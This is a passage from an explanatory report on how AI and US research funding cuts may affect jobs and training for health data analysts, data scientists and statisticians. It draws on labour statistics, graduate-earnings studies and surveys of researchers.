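By contrast, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that data scientists will be among the ten fastest-growing occupations, partly because employers will need them to develop and use AI. The table combines figures from the bureau's *Fastest growing occupations* with those for statisticians, a group that includes biostatisticians, from the previous year's *Mathematicians and Statisticians*.

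| Occupation | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs ten years later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | 275,600 (2025) | 371,000 | 34.6% |
| Epidemiologists | 12,800 (2025) | 15,200 | 18.7% |
| Statisticians | 32,200 (2024) | 34,900 | 9% |
| All occupations | 170.3 million (2025) | 176.2 million | 3.5% |

These projections are weak evidence against the warning because they assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. The Bureau also assumes full employment in 2035, so its method can't produce a forecast in which AI puts a large share of the workforce out of work.

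The recent counts are better evidence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists*, the US had 245,900 data scientists in 2024, so the 2025 figure is 12% higher. Their median pay rose by about 7%, from $112,590 to $120,230. If employers had already been replacing data scientists on a large scale, both numbers should have been lower.

Even so, the counts could be missing a recent change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, found 262,440 data scientists and 29,030 statisticians in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. The survey combines six rounds of responses going back to November 2022, so a sudden fall in hiring would take time to show up. The last round also came before the much stronger AI agents of 2026.

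Most data scientists don't work on health research. Only 5%, or about 12,000 people, worked in scientific research and development in 2024, while 10% worked for insurers. Bioinformaticians are harder to count because the survey doesn't list them separately. They are probably spread across broader groups, such as "biological scientists, all other", which had 55,850 jobs.

Job advertisements give a partial view of demand for health data analysts. On ASU's page, the companies that had recently posted the most jobs for statisticians were Cytel (165) and Parexel (104), which both help drug companies run clinical trials. The page doesn't show whether postings are rising or falling. R&D World described the wider market for AI and data jobs in late 2025 as large but cooling.

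### Are there fewer first jobs?

The best evidence for the warning concerns recent graduates. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, describes a working paper by economists affiliated with the US Census Bureau. They sorted college subjects into ten groups by exposure to AI and used administrative records to track graduates' earnings. Computer science, accounting and engineering were among the most exposed subjects, while nursing and education were among the least exposed.

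For graduates in the most exposed subjects, the chance of having a job soon after college fell by five percentage points compared with the years before ChatGPT, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. About half of the drop in earnings came from lower pay in the industries that employ these graduates, and the rest came from a shift into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and shops. The effects shrank as graduates got further from college but remained substantial for the most exposed subjects.

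Comparing degree subjects helps to rule out a general slowdown, which would hurt nursing graduates too, but it is less useful for ruling out a slump in particular industries. The gap opened immediately after ChatGPT came out, before most employers had time to reorganise work around it, so at least the early part of the decline probably had other causes. Health research often requires a master's degree or a doctorate, so the results for college graduates may not apply to people who stayed on to study biostatistics.

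Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk* reports a similar pattern from a study that measured which tasks people actually use AI for. Early data showed slower hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs, but overall unemployment had hardly changed since late 2022. Computer programmers were among the most exposed.

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, covers office work as a whole. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Most of the gap comes from employers not hiring people rather than from people losing their jobs.

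In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. For example, if 30 of every 100 postings were normally entry-level, the number would fall to between 27.6 and 29.1. The share barely changed across the whole economy.

The report doesn't single out people who analyse health data, and it doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. It lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

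### How much is due to cuts in research funding?

Funding cuts have given health researchers in the US another, more immediate reason to worry. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers by the news site STAT, more than a quarter of labs had laid off staff and 40% had cancelled planned projects, according to Cummings (2026), in *Survey*. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that 27% of the respondents had got back none of their funding after the initial cuts, and 26% only some.

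Congress approved $47.2 billion for NIH for the 2026 financial year, but The Analytical Scientist reports that funding remained uncertain. Fewer labs will get grants, according to The Transmitter, because NIH can now commit several years of a grant's money at once. Suppose NIH has $10 million for new five-year grants of $500,000 a year. It can start 20 grants if it pays one year at a time, but only four if it pays for all five years up front.

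Statisticians are particularly vulnerable to government cuts because 17% of them worked for the federal government in 2024. Cuts at the Department of Health and Human Services in early 2025 affected thousands of staff at NIH and the FDA, according to BioSpace's *Increasingly Competitive Job Market Worries, Frustrates Biopharma Professionals*. BioSpace also counted about 42,700 drug and biotechnology employees affected by actual or planned job cuts that year, 47% more than in 2024. Many of those people will have applied for the same jobs as new graduates.

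These numbers cover all kinds of staff, so they can't show how many analysts lost their jobs, or how many of those losses were due to AI. But lost grants and AI should affect jobs differently. A lost grant threatens everyone in a lab, including the technicians who handle the samples, but has no effect on an insurance company. AI should mostly reduce hiring for routine coding, including at companies that get no public money. A study that compared job postings for junior analysts and laboratory technicians, inside and outside publicly funded research, could start to separate the two effects.

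Drug companies are still hiring for some roles. In a late-2025 BioSpace survey of 136 people who knew about their organisations' hiring, 64% said their organisation was recruiting, up from 59% a year earlier, and AI specialists were a priority. The figure was only 37% among respondents at organisations with fewer than 50 employees. An experienced data scientist may benefit from this demand, but a laboratory biologist who has just lost a job probably can't fill those posts without retraining.

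### How will new analysts learn?

Even if the total number of jobs does not fall, new analysts may lose the routine work that teaches them to judge an analysis. Irwin and Brown cite this as one of the warnings in the Burning Glass report. An analyst who has only ever used AI-written code may mistake a suspiciously high AUROC for success, whereas someone who writes her own code has to look for the cause and may discover that she chose her measurements before splitting the data.

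To review the LLMs' output, the 2026 study relied on people who had learned to code without AI. If labs stop hiring beginners because AI writes code more cheaply, they will eventually run short of people who can do this review. No single lab has much reason to prevent the shortage, because it would bear the cost of training beginners who may leave for another employer.

Universities could take over some of the training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers guidance already leaves most of it to them, listing no on-the-job training as typically necessary for data scientists or statisticians. The Bureau also still tells students in both fields to learn programming languages, which remains good advice because people need to be able to read code to check it.

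Some students already practise directing LLMs in class, as in Ma and Ji's experiment at Duke University, but they also need practice in finding errors. A lecturer could hand out AI-written programs with planted errors, such as counting missing values as preterm births, and mark students on how many they find. Students could also write down the result they expect before they run the code, so they notice when a score is suspiciously good.

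Employers can divide the work in a similar way. A junior analyst writes the plan, AI writes the code, and the junior explains each step to a senior colleague before anyone uses the result. This is slower than letting the senior analyst work alone with AI, but the junior gets practice in the tasks AI does least well.

The funding cuts may mean fewer people get any of this training. The Transmitter reports that graduate programmes in neuroscience were wary of admitting large classes in autumn 2026. In the STAT survey, two-thirds of researchers said they now advise students to look for careers outside academia.
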